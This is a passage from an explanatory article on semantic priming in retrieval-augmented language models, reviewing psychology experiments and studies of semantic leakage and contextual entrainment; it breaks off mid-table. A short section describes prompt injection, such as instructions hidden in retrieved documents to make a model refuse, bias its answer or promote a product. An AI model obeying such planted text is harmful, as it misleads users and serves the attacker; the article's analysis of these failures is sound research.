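# Semantic priming in retrieval-augmented language models: how words in retrieved text steer the answer

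## What does it mean for retrieved words to prime an answer?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions using documents. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In RAG, a search component fetches passages relevant to a question, and the model receives them with the question before it writes anything. Organisations use RAG to let people ask questions about manuals, court records or medical literature, since the model can then use facts that were missing from its training data.

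Semantic priming is a term from psychology for the influence of a word's associations on a later response. In RAG, it means that a word or phrase in a retrieved passage (the prime) steers the answer toward a particular meaning or emphasis. This is a problem when the passage as a whole doesn't support that meaning or emphasis. The prime changes the answer's framing, which includes the kind of situation the model treats the question as being about and what the answer stresses. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) takes the concept of a frame from cognitive semantics, where a frame determines which relations in a situation matter and what counts as an appropriate judgment about it.

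### From question to answer

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a useful example of a retrieval pipeline, meant to resemble those in industry. Before any query arrives, the software splits the documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts each query the same way and retrieves the chunks whose numbers are closest. Another language model then reorders these chunks by relevance, and the software keeps only the top few.

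The software then pastes the remaining chunks and the user's question into one prompt, a step that *GuidedRAG* (2026) calls augmentation. The model that reads this prompt and writes the answer is called the reader model, or the reader.

The reader handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

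$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The relative probability of two candidate tokens depends only on the difference between their logits. Suppose an answer has begun "The researchers ensured reliability by", and the two leading candidates are "comparing" with a logit of 5.0 and "testing" with 4.0 (made-up numbers). "Comparing" is then $e^{1}$, or about 2.7, times as likely as "testing". If something in the passage adds 1.5 to the logit of "testing", "testing" becomes about 1.65 times as likely as "comparing". The chosen token joins the context, and everything afterwards has to continue from it. "On held-out data" is a more natural continuation of "testing" than of "comparing", so a modest change to the logit of one early token can determine the framing of a whole paragraph.

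Attention heads carry the influence of retrieved words to the position where the model is writing. A head is a component of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. For the current position, it assigns a weight to each earlier token and passes information forward in proportion to those weights. The instructions, the question and the retrieved passages form one sequence, and heads can draw on any token in it, whether it supplies evidence or is only incidental wording.

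A model can have the right passage in that sequence and still answer wrongly. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models by giving them an excerpt containing the answer to a question about a Wikipedia paragraph. With that excerpt alone, Phi-2 produced exactly the right answer 52.5% of the time. Adding 19 similar-looking excerpts that didn't contain the answer lowered this to 24.5%, and replacing 15 of the 19 with less relevant text of about the same length raised it to 30.5%. So part of the damage came from the content of the added excerpts rather than their length. The other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, recovered by a similar amount, but its gain in exact matches could have been chance, and the gain disappeared when the excerpts were 80 words long instead of 50. Both models are tiny by current standards. The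 experiment also varied whole passages, so it doesn't show what any single word in them does.

### Priming in psychology

In the founding experiment, reported in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971) showed 12 high-school students two strings of letters at a time and asked them to press "yes" if both were words. Some pairs were associated words (BREAD and BUTTER), some were unassociated words (BREAD and DOCTOR), and others included a nonword such as MARB. Correct "yes" responses took an average of 855 milliseconds for associated pairs and 940 for unassociated ones, with no reliable difference in errors. Another 12 students judged whether the two strings were of the same kind (both words or both nonwords), and they were 117 milliseconds faster on associated pairs than on unassociated ones.

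In *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages*, Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues analysed data from 25,163 participants in 19 languages and again found faster responses to words that followed a related word. The effect is small (23 to 25 milliseconds in an earlier large study in English) and noisy. When Buchanan and colleagues split each participant's trials in half, the priming scores from the two halves had an estimated reliability of only .08.

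The best-known explanation of priming comes from Collins and Loftus (1975), in *A Spreading-Activation Theory of Semantic Processing*. They treat memory as a network of concepts. Processing one concept, such as bread, activates its node, and the activation spreads along links to neighbouring nodes, such as butter. Because those neighbours are already partly active, they are easier to retrieve.

*The influence of prime characteristics in semantic priming* (Mangat, Taikh and colleagues, 2026) reviews other explanations of priming. In some, people predict the coming word, a strategy that probably needs about 300 milliseconds' notice. In others, people recognise the target and then realise that it goes with the prime, which biases them toward the response "word". Meyer and Schvaneveldt pointed out that their result did not require anyone to have retrieved a word's meaning. They suggested that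 memory might work like a magnetic tape, on which nearby locations take less time to reach.

The analogy with language models justifies asking whether a word can affect a response through its associations when the task gives no reason for that effect. It also supplies a method of varying the relation between prime and target while holding the rest fixed. The word-swap test applies this method to RAG by comparing answers to two versions of a passage that state the same facts but differ in one suspect term.

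We can learn very little about mechanism from the analogy. To find out whether anything like spreading activation happens inside a transformer, we have to examine its attention heads and logits, not reaction times. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) gives some reason for caution, since it reports that repeated exposure to a word works differently in humans, in base models (trained only to predict text) and in models further trained to follow instructions.

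The outcomes also differ, because priming made the students faster at a response that was correct either way, whereas it changes the RAG answer itself. A retrieved passage is meant to have some influence on the answer, while BREAD gave the students no information about whether DOCTOR is a word.

### A constructed example

The following passage is invented, as are the answers to it.

> We interviewed 31 site supervisors about how their crews report near misses. We strengthened the findings by cross-validation against the sites' incident records and by having a second coder classify the transcripts without seeing the first coder's labels.

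A user asks how the researchers made sure their findings were reliable. The intended answer is that they compared supervisors' accounts with the incident records, and had another person classify the transcripts independently to see whether the two classifications agreed. The primed answer is that they used cross-validation, testing their results on held-out data to confirm that the findings generalised beyond the training sample.

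That second answer describes a real procedure. In machine learning, cross-validation estimates how well a predictive model will do on data it was not fitted to. In the common version, an analyst splits the data into $k$ equal parts, often 5 or 10, fits the model on all but one of them and measures its error $E_i$ on the part left out. The analyst repeats this until every part has had its turn, then averages:

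$$\text{CV} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} E_i$$

Nothing in the interview study corresponds to any of this. It has no predictive model and no error to average. The second coder even worked on the same transcripts as the first, which is close to the opposite of holding data out. Yet the wrong answer would probably survive a casual check, because the search step did its job, the passage is accurate and the suspicious word really does occur in it. (Qualitative researchers more often write "triangulation" for comparing sources, and with that word the problem might never have come up.)

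### Two routes to the same wrong answer

One source of priming is the term itself. A model's default sense for an ambiguous term is the meaning it gives when the context doesn't show which sense is intended. For "cross-validation", the default is very likely the statistical sense, because so much technical text uses it. The error occurs when the model uses the default even though the context shows that another sense is intended, as the words "between the interviews, the sites' incident records and a second coder" do here. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a small example from a labelling task without retrieval, in which a general-purpose model failed to mark "dressings" as a specialist term in a post-surgical context, apparently because it defaulted to the culinary sense.

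The other route is through word associations. "Coder", "classified" and "labels" are all common in writing about machine learning. Together with "cross-validation", they might raise the logits of "held-out" and "training sample" even in a model that could define every word in the passage correctly.

Researchers have named two effects closely related to this route. Semantic leakage occurs when the meaning of task-irrelevant words in the prompt unduly influences the generated text. Contextual entrainment is a model's tendency to give higher probability to tokens that have already appeared in its context. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) separates the spread of meaning between related words from the effect of repetition. Filling the context with words related to a target substantially raised the probability of the target's synonyms, while repeating the target raised its own probability but had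 little effect on its synonyms. The prompts were artificial word sequences, not retrieved passages.

Either route can produce the same sentence, and both could contribute to it. Defining the term in the passage helps to tell them apart. If the passage read "cross-validation, that is, checking each source against the others", the meaning would be clear, so if the answer still drifted toward held-out data, that would suggest the term's associations were responsible. Replacing the term with "cross-checking" is less informative because it removes both the ambiguity and the term's associations, so an improved answer would show that the term mattered but not how.

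The cause is even harder to identify in examples from the field. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (2025) describes answers to queries about trans male patients that mixed in information about trans patients assigned male at birth, even though the answers affirmed the correct definition of the term. The model seems to have fallen back on a default sense of the term, but a search step that retrieved pages about the wrong patients could produce the same answers.

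### Errors that look similar

Most of the ways RAG systems fail are not priming. Priming presupposes that the right passage was retrieved, whereas in failed retrieval the reader model never receives the evidence. For example, when Leung and colleagues asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the search missed the decisive chunk because the chunk used "the country" where the query used "the Philippines". The reader model had only a vaguer passage.

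Inventing facts is a different failure from priming. When asked for a patient's medical history, the model in the same study answered Parkinson's disease, although the patient had been generally healthy and the retrieved text didn't mention the disease. The distinction isn't sharp, since "held-out data" in the constructed example is also, strictly speaking, an invention. But the invention in a primed answer can be traced to the passage's wording, and changing that wording should remove it.

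With false evidence, the passage is wrong and the answer follows it. *RAG-Stress* (2026) creates this condition by editing one assertion in a text to support a wrong answer, then counts how often a model that was right without retrieval changes its answer. If someone altered the interview passage to say 13 supervisors and the answer repeated 13, that would be the same kind of error.

A reader can also ignore the evidence. For example, it might answer the reliability question by saying that researchers usually record and transcribe their interviews, which is general knowledge and doesn't come from the passage. The default-sense route is similar, because something learned in training again overrides the text, but there the model uses the passage's term and gives it the wrong meaning.

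An honest author can prime a model through an unlucky choice of word, without giving it a command or intending an attack. Hiding instructions in a document, by contrast, is an attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) describes earlier work that paired the user's query with templated instructions to make a model refuse or give a biased response. Another example would be a line buried in an incident record that tells the model to recommend a certain safety product.

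Leung and colleagues sort RAG errors into 16 types, none of which is priming. The cross-validation answer would best fit under "misinterpretation", where the reader misuses or misrepresents what it retrieved. Their example is an answer that merged the facts about two defendants. The label is accurate, but it doesn't indicate that one word's associations might have caused the error.

### When priming is legitimate

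Context should influence how a model reads a word, so that "bank" means one thing in a passage about flooding and another in a passage about mortgages. Models often do this well. *Aynaz* (2026), a tool that uses a small local model to explain words in a document, picked the document's sense in 91 of 93 cases where a word had several. If the constructed passage had described a model for predicting accidents, the same term would have prompted "held-out data", and that answer would have been correct.

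Related text can also help a model recall facts from its training. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) collected the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning about trivia-like questions and removed those that revealed the answer. Giving the model the remaining facts with its reasoning switched off recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. They call this factual priming, an idea they borrow from Collins and Loftus and offer as a hypothesis. When the recalled facts were false, the final answer was more likely to be false too, a risk that also matters for RAG.

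Priming is a fault when words influence the answer in a way the evidence does not warrant. If two wordings of a passage state the same facts, a careful person would draw the same answer from both, so a model whose answer changes has responded to something other than the evidence. This test is hard to apply in some cases, because near-synonyms seldom state exactly the same facts, and an author's choice of a technical term can be a real clue about method. Some passages are also ambiguous. If a report says only "we cross-validated the results", it is reasonable to assume the statistical meaning but wrong to present it as certain.

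### An unsettled name and a missing experiment

"Semantic priming" is not an established term in RAG research, and "priming" already has several other meanings in related work. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), "priming" refers to a side effect of training. After learning from one text in which "vermilion" was the colour of joy, a model then used the word for human skin, polluted water and sand. Training changes the model's parameters, whereas a retrieved passage does not.

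When models grade search results, poor documents early in a batch tend to raise the scores of later ones, an effect that *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) calls "threshold priming". *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) uses "priming" to mean that a model's continuation aligns with an earlier sentence in vocabulary, meaning and grammar.

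In *Pavlov's Dog and Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different analogy, calling the outsized effect of small amounts of fresh text "context conditioning". They report it both for helpful cultural examples and for harmful snippets that made up under 3% of the retrieved documents. Their term covers much more than word associations. The comparison with Pavlov is also looser than the one with priming, since his dogs learned over repeated trials and a reader model responds at once without learning anything lasting.

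Searches up to December 2026 found no study that traces the whole process from a term with strong connotations in a retrieved passage to a misframed answer. Existing experiments test parts of this process. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) gave Google's Gemma 4 two blocks of text that recommended different words, and varied the headers and phrasing while keeping the disagreement the same. This isolates the effect of wording, but it measures which block's recommendation the model adopts, and neither block contains a term that the model could take in the wrong sense.

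*Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026) comes closer to measuring how words in a prompt affect the answer. It added nudging paragraphs to prompts that asked GPT-5 to interpret citations in scholarly texts, then tracked 78 vocabulary items from those paragraphs. The nudges measurably affected the model's wording and which interpretations it offered. But these paragraphs were put in the prompt to steer the model. No one has yet measured how strongly a retrieved passage steers a model when it just happens to contain a word like "cross-validation".

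## Do unrelated words in a prompt change what a model writes?

Unrelated words in a prompt do change what a model writes. Evidence for this dates from 2019, although most of it comes from prompts of one or two sentences. Almost none of the experiments below involve retrieval. They test one part of the process, which is whether the associations of a word with no role in the task can change a model's output.

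### Early tests on BERT

The first tests used BERT, an early Google model that predicts a missing word from the text on both sides of the gap. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) took fill-in-the-blank statements that the larger version of BERT completed correctly, such as "Birds can ___", and put a wrong word and a question mark in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". BERT then answered "talk" instead of "fly", though a person would ignore this "misprime". Given "Cicero? Platonism is named after ___", it answered "Cicero" instead of "Plato".

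Some kinds of misprime caused more errors than others. For "Munich is located in ___", the misprime could be a random word ("Dinosaurs?"), the right answer to a different question of the same kind ("Somalia?"), or a wrong answer to which BERT already gave a high probability ("Prussia?"). In the largest group of statements, 7,034 facts from Wikidata, random words made BERT miss 22.1% of the answers it had previously got right. Right answers to other questions made it miss 48.3%, and its own likely wrong answers 59.9%. When Kassner and Schütze put 20 short neutral sentences between the last kind of misprime and the statement, BERT still missed 41.2%.

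Both results matter for RAG, where the words in a relevant passage are usually plausible and may be far from the end of the prompt. But in the published examples BERT mostly repeated the misprime itself, so the experiment tests contextual entrainment more than word associations. A word followed by a question mark also looks somewhat like a suggested answer. Kassner and Schütze give one example that is more natural, "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of ___", which BERT completed with "Antioch" instead of "Jerusalem".

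To separate association from repetition, an experiment has to measure the probability of a word other than the prime. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, did this with 2,112 word sets from a large study of priming in people. Each set had a target ("pilot"), a related prime ("airplane") and an unrelated prime ("table"). They put one prime in front of a sentence with the target missing, as in "airplane. I want to become a ___", and compared the target's probability after each prime. Their measure, facilitation, is

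$$F = \log_2 P(T \mid R, C) - \log_2 P(T \mid U, C)$$

where $T$ is the target, $R$ and $U$ are the related and unrelated primes, and $C$ is the sentence. If $F = 1$, the target is twice as likely after the related prime as after the unrelated one.

Facilitation was largest when the sentence gave no clue to the missing word ("the last word of this sentence is ___") and shrank as the sentence narrowed the options. Priming therefore seems less likely to affect a RAG model's output when the retrieved passage contains the answer, since such a passage narrows the options a great deal.

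However, in the most informative sentences the related word often made the target less likely. In "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast", BERT gave "bacon" a probability of 0.78 after the unrelated prime "meteorite", but after "pork", "bacon" was no longer among its top five guesses. In a sentence about a young artist, "painting" had a probability of 0.79 after "champagne" and 0.10 after "drawing", so $F = \log_2(0.10/0.79)$, or about −3. BERT gave most of the remaining probability to "drawing" itself. An informative context therefore generally weakens priming, but a close competitor of the right word can still displace it. "Held-out data" and "incident records" are close competitors of this kind in the cross-validation example.

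### Semantic leakage

Whereas BERT only fills in missing words, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect in models that write continuous text. Their paper, *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, introduced the term "semantic leakage". GPT-4o completed the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". It completed "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with eucalyptus leaves.

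They wrote 109 test prompts of this kind, each containing a concept that should not affect the answer, such as a colour, an animal or a person's job. Each was paired with a control prompt that left the concept out ("His favorite food is"). They ran the pairs on 13 models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Each model ran at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with ten samples per prompt where possible. Higher temperatures make the choice of each token more random.

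For each pair, they measured how similar the concept was to the test output and to the control output. The pair scores 1 if the test output is closer to the concept, 0 if the control output is closer, and 0.5 if they tie. Leak-Rate is the average score, expressed as a percentage:

$$\text{Leak-Rate} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad s_i \in \{0,\ 0.5,\ 1\}$$

Suppose there are four pairs. In three, the test output is closer to the concept. In the fourth, the model gives the same answer to both prompts, which counts as a tie. The Leak-Rate is $(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4$, or 87.5%.

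A Leak-Rate of 50% means no leakage, because an irrelevant concept should make the test output closer about half the time. A higher score can therefore overstate the share of answers that the concept affected. As a rough model, suppose that a share $q$ of pairs leak and the rest split evenly. The Leak-Rate (as a fraction) is then $L = q + (1-q)/2$, so $q = 2L - 1$. GPT-4o scored 76.9% on one measure, which under this model means that about 54% of pairs leaked. Leak-Rate also ignores the size of each difference, so a faint resemblance counts as much as an obvious one, such as the mention of eucalyptus leaves.

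Gonen and colleagues used three automatic measures of similarity. BERTScore compares two texts token by token, while SentenceBERT and an OpenAI embedding model turn each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists. Some of the Leak-Rates, averaged over the four temperatures, were:

| Model | BERTScore | SentenceBERT | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 70.4 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 69.6 | 65.9 | 75.5 |
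| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 78.1 | 68.8 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 71.6 | 68.1 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 76.3 | 71.2 | 77.3 |

All 13 models scored above 50% on all three measures, but the measures give different estimates of the amount of leakage. By the same rough calculation, GPT-4o leaked in 41% of pairs when measured with SentenceBERT and 70% when measured with the OpenAI model. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025), a study of how emotional wording leaks into text, argues that comparing single words with whole sentences in this way is ill-defined.

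As a check on the automatic scores, two English speakers who didn't know the study's purpose read pairs of outputs and chose the one more related to the concept, or neither. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B, their choices gave an average Leak-Rate of 66.7%, somewhat below the automatic scores. The two people agreed fairly well with each other (a rank correlation of 0.68) but much less with BERTScore (0.39). So the overall effect is real, but an automatic score is a poor guide to whether any particular answer leaked.

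Instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than their base versions, and on BERTScore the difference was statistically significant for every pair except Llama 2 13B. Gonen and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning rewards specific, informative answers, and a leaked answer is often more specific than a generic one. They didn't test that explanation. This matters for RAG because reader models are normally instruction-tuned.

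The effect also appeared in longer outputs. GPT-4o's story about a child named Coral took place by the sea, and the model suggested blueberry pancakes to someone who wanted to use a blue pan. Stories about children with 23 such names had Leak-Rates between 60.9% and 78.7%, depending on the measure. Human judges found similar rates for GPT-4o in Chinese and Hebrew. A few test prompts used idioms, which models sometimes interpret literally. That problem is closer to the default senses discussed later.

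All these numbers come from models that date from 2024 or earlier, and several generations have followed them. Gonen and colleagues also wrote the prompts to contain strong associations, so a Leak-Rate of 77% does not estimate how often leakage occurs in ordinary use.

They also point out that whether leakage is good or bad depends on the user and the application. A story about Coral probably benefits from some seashells. But a person's favourite colour has almost nothing to do with their job, and an answer that treats the colour as evidence of the job is wrong in the same way as the primed answer about cross-validation.

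### Is the model just guessing about the person?

"School bus driver" could be a reasonable answer, since the prompt gives only one fact about the man and a model trying to say something specific about him might reasonably use it. If that were the whole explanation, leakage would just be the result of describing someone from very little information, and it would matter little for passages that describe their subject in detail.

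In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested whether a concept linked to one person affects what a model writes about another, using prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". They wrote 246 prompts in this form and in two others where both sentences were about the same person, and ran them on eight small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In all nine models, the concept leaked into the completions even when it was linked to a different person. In four, it leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person.

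In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues asked models for the likely gender of a person who had either engaged with something stereotypically gendered or merely come across it. Walking past a cosmetics store, unlike shopping at one, is hardly any evidence of a person's gender. Yet for female-associated concepts, such chance encounters raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Over all concepts, chance encounters shifted answers 73% as much as direct engagement did.

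Across four base models, chance encounters changed the log-odds of a stereotyped pronoun by 0.66 on average, compared with 0.81 for engagement. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, encounters multiplied the odds by about 1.9 and engagement by about 2.2. So most of the effect doesn't depend on inferring anything about the person.

These results suggest that a word in a retrieved passage can affect the answer even when the passage uses it to describe something other than what the user asked about. This makes the research more relevant to RAG, because retrieved passages usually mention many things the user didn't ask about.

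### Do larger models leak less?

In *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, Smilga (2025) tested four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On the original 109 prompts, the Leak-Rates measured with BERTScore were 69.3%, 75.2%, 83.0% and 74.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. On 720 new prompts about colours, the smallest model again leaked least and the second largest leaked most. Much of the second-largest model's score came from repeating words from the prompt. For example, it gave a cake with tangerine orange icing "tangerine orange" candles.

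The smallest models leaked less because they ignored the color in the prompt. They continued with the same tree in the yard whether the house was charcoal black or emerald green. If the control prompt produces the same sentence, the pair is a tie, which pulls the Leak-Rate towards 50%. A model can therefore score well by ignoring its context, which would make it useless for answering from retrieved text. Smilga similarly notes that larger models leaked more but also wrote more varied text that responded better to the prompt.

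Studies of newer models also found little leakage in the smallest ones. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave a model a secret word and asked it to write a short story without mentioning or hinting at the word. Another copy of the model then read two stories and guessed which one was written with a given secret word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

No story contained its secret word, but the guesser was still right 79.3% of the time for Llama 4 Maverick, 78.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, 77.6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 70.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the secret word was "violin", Sonnet described a slender stringed instrument and someone drawing a bow across it. The guesser was right only 41.9% of the time for GPT-5.4, significantly worse than chance. The secret word therefore still seems to have influenced GPT-5.4's stories, but in a way that misled the guesser.

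Holtzman and West found no detectable leakage in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but guesses were right 84% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter model. For Gemma 3, the share of correct guesses rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion.

This test is sensitive enough to detect whether a word leaves any trace, but it is a poor measure of how large the trace is. The prompt also draws attention to the secret word by forbidding it, so the word is far from incidental. When the prompt said only "Your word is" followed by the word, with no request for secrecy, guesses were right 97–100% of the time for four of the five main models. But a writer given a word and asked for a story could reasonably assume that the story should be about the word.

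In *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, Abram (2026) used primes unrelated to the task. The prompt began with five examples of an assistant being asked to think of a number and giving one. It then asked for 20 historical or fictional guests for a dinner party. The numbers were arbitrary in some versions, and in others they were lucky numbers, emergency codes or codes used by white supremacists. Abram ran each version 100 times on three Claude models and counted the villains and authoritarian figures among the guests.

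The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, chose much the same guests whatever the numbers were. Sonnet 4.6 shifted the most, and after the extremist codes it produced a few lists of only Nazi leaders. The most capable model, Opus 4.6, also shifted towards darker figures, but a quarter to half as much as Sonnet.

Abram concludes that susceptibility increases with capability, because a model needs rich cultural associations before they can influence it. That fits Haiku's result, but it doesn't explain why Opus was influenced less than Sonnet. Abram suggests that Opus may have recognised the numbers as irrelevant, or that its safety training may have blocked the worst answers. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The difference matters because safety training that keeps Nazis off guest lists wouldn't stop a harmless phrase such as "held-out data" from influencing an answer.

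Unrelated words in a prompt affect very small models less, mostly because these models respond less to context of any kind. Among larger models, the effect shows no consistent trend with size. These studies give no evidence that greater capability alone removes the effect, but none of them tested the strongest models of late 2026.

### Wording, form and rare cues

Part of the effect Abram measured came from the format of the examples rather than their meaning. Every set of examples, including the lucky numbers, made Sonnet's guests darker than a prompt with no examples did. When the five answers were nonsense strings such as "blarn" and "snem", about 40% of Sonnet's responses ignored the dinner party and gave more nonsense. The effect of the extremist codes' meaning is therefore measured by comparing their results with those for the arbitrary numbers, since a comparison with the no-example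 prompt overstates it.

The same problem affects attempts to measure priming in RAG, since adding a passage changes the prompt's length and layout as well as its vocabulary. The word-swap test avoids this problem.

*Patterns of Priming in Production* (September 2026) examined sentence structure and word choice together. In English, a transfer can be described as "gave the man the book" or "gave the book to the man". The study gave seven base models a sentence in one form, then had them complete an unrelated beginning such as "The student sent the". The models used that form more often than they did after the other form, a sentence of another kind, or no sentence. The effect was generally stronger when the new beginning reused a noun from the first sentence.

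Completions that copied the structure also resembled the earlier sentence more in wording and meaning. For one model, Phi-2, the average similarity was 0.36 when the structure matched and 0.26 when it didn't. With a reused noun, these averages rose to 0.48 and 0.36.

The study reports only an association, and some of it may be mechanical, since two sentences built around giving something to someone will share words anyway. It still raises the possibility that a reader model that copies a passage's phrasing also copies some of its vocabulary. For example, an answer that starts with the passage's phrase "by cross-validation against" also repeats the ambiguous term in it.

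Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim about which words matter: that new or rare cues have an influence out of proportion to their length. To explain it they borrow the Rescorla–Wagner model, a theory of how animals learn associations:

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i \beta \Big(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\Big)$$

Here $\Delta V_i$ is the change in the strength of cue $i$, $\alpha_i$ is how noticeable the cue is, $\beta$ is a learning rate, $\lambda$ is the outcome, and the sum is what all the cues together predict. A noticeable cue followed by a surprising outcome produces a large change. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rare words act as noticeable cues, and that attention shifts towards them as the model processes the text.

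In a RAG system, this would make an out-of-place technical term especially influential. For example, "cross-validation" would stand out more in a passage about site supervisors than in a statistics paper. But the equation is only an analogy, and Zhang and colleagues don't measure any of its terms inside a model. Their evidence is also indirect, since the harmful snippets they added to retrieved text may have affected the output because they were biased rather than because they were rare. To tell which, they would need to compare a common and a rare word with the same meaning, and they don't.

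### When related context improves the answer

Related words can also be useful. In their work on factual priming, Gekhman and colleagues found that recalled facts helped Gemini 2.5 Flash answer questions. They had to rule out the possibility that the added length alone explained the improvement, because any extra tokens give a model more computation before it answers. On one set of 1,000 questions, the model was right 20.6% of the time without reasoning, and 26.2% of the time when its reasoning was only "Let me think." repeated to the usual length.

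Researchers compared lists of related facts with meaningless filler of similar length, and the facts helped the model considerably more. In one test, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning switched off, it answered wrongly both with and without the filler. When given the facts it had recalled about the other kings, with the answer removed, it named the right one.

The same mechanism can also make answers less accurate. On the first question set, 41.4% of final answers were right when all the recalled facts were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On a second set, built from simple templates, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with false facts were still less accurate, though apparently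 by a smaller margin.

The model had produced these facts itself while answering questions from memory. A RAG passage is supposed to supply the answer, so the model has less to recall. Still, a passage about the kings of Nepal should make other kings of Nepal easier to recall. The term "cross-validation" is a problem because it makes the wrong procedure easier to recall.

### From short prompts to retrieved passages

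The average effect in RAG is probably smaller than you would expect from the Leak-Rates, for a few reasons.

The prompts in these studies give the model little information. In "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", the koalas are the only specific detail, and the prompt doesn't include what the man eats. A good retrieved passage, by contrast, contains the answer, and Misra and colleagues found that associations matter less when the context already points to a particular word. Long passages also contain many words with different associations, which may weaken each other's effects. Holtzman and West suggest that a longer, richer prompt might mask their secret words this way, though they didn't test it.

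Short prompts may also make an irrelevant word look relevant. If someone mentions koalas and then asks about food, a listener might wonder whether the koalas are a hint. Most words in a retrieved passage have an obvious reason to be there, so a model may be less likely to treat them as hints.

Leakage also depends on the task. In Holtzman and West's study, it disappeared in short jokes, partly because the models told stock jokes. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. In five-paragraph essays, which are nearly as long as the stories, only Llama 4 clearly leaked. A question like "How many supervisors did they interview?" leaves even less room for unrelated words than an essay does. Leakage was also weaker when the secrets were ordinary nouns such as "panel" and "consumer". For the four models that had leaked clearly, the guesses were right 60–70% of the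 time with these nouns.

There are also reasons to expect the effect to persist. The words in a retrieved passage are related to the question, and in the BERT experiments plausible competitors did far more damage than random words. Twenty neutral sentences reduced that damage but did not remove it. Several words in a passage can also steer the model in the same direction, as "coder", "classified" and "labels" do in the constructed example, whereas these studies mostly used one prime at a time.

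Unrelated words might affect a model's writing more when they appear in the user's message. When Holtzman and West moved the secret there from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the guesses became more accurate for every model they compared. For DeepSeek V3.2, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 93.6%. RAG software often puts retrieved text in the same message as the question.

Unrelated words therefore probably have the most effect on open questions, such as requests to summarise a report or explain a method ("How did the researchers make sure their findings were reliable?"), because the evidence leaves the model many choices about what to emphasise and how to describe it. A request for a date or a count is much safer, unless the passage contains another date or count that the model could mistake for the answer.

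All of this is extrapolation. An obvious next experiment is to put the existing prompt pairs inside longer and longer passages and measure how quickly the Leak-Rate falls towards 50%. Chen and colleagues kept their prompts short because it is hard to attribute a change to one word in long natural text. In October 2026 they still listed measuring leakage in long contexts as future work.

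## How do context words act inside the model?

Contextual entrainment, the rise in a word's probability simply because it is in the prompt, is the best understood effect of context words inside a model, and researchers have traced it to particular attention heads. But it explains only part of priming. It explains why "cross-validation" becomes more likely after a passage that contains the word, but not why the wrong answer in the constructed example also includes "held-out data", which is not in the passage.

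### Contextual entrainment

The term comes from Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, who built prompts from a dataset of simple facts. The facts covered 15 relations, such as countries and their capitals or fruits and their colours. Each prompt was a question with one piece of context in front of it. For "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", where the right answer is "orange", the context could be:

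- related, a true statement about another item of the same kind ("On the inside, bananas are white")
- irrelevant, a true statement about something else ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa")
- random, a single word ("Promotion")
- counterfactual, a false statement about another item of the same kind ("On the inside, bananas are green")

Niu and colleagues then compared the logit of the context's key word ("white", "Ottawa", "Promotion" or "green") with and without the context. They did this for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In all five models the logit rose, even when the context was one random word. These are the averages for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B:

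| Context | Change in the context word's logit | Probability of the context word | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | +4.08 | 0.48% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant | +4.92 | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| Random | +4.01 | 0.03% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

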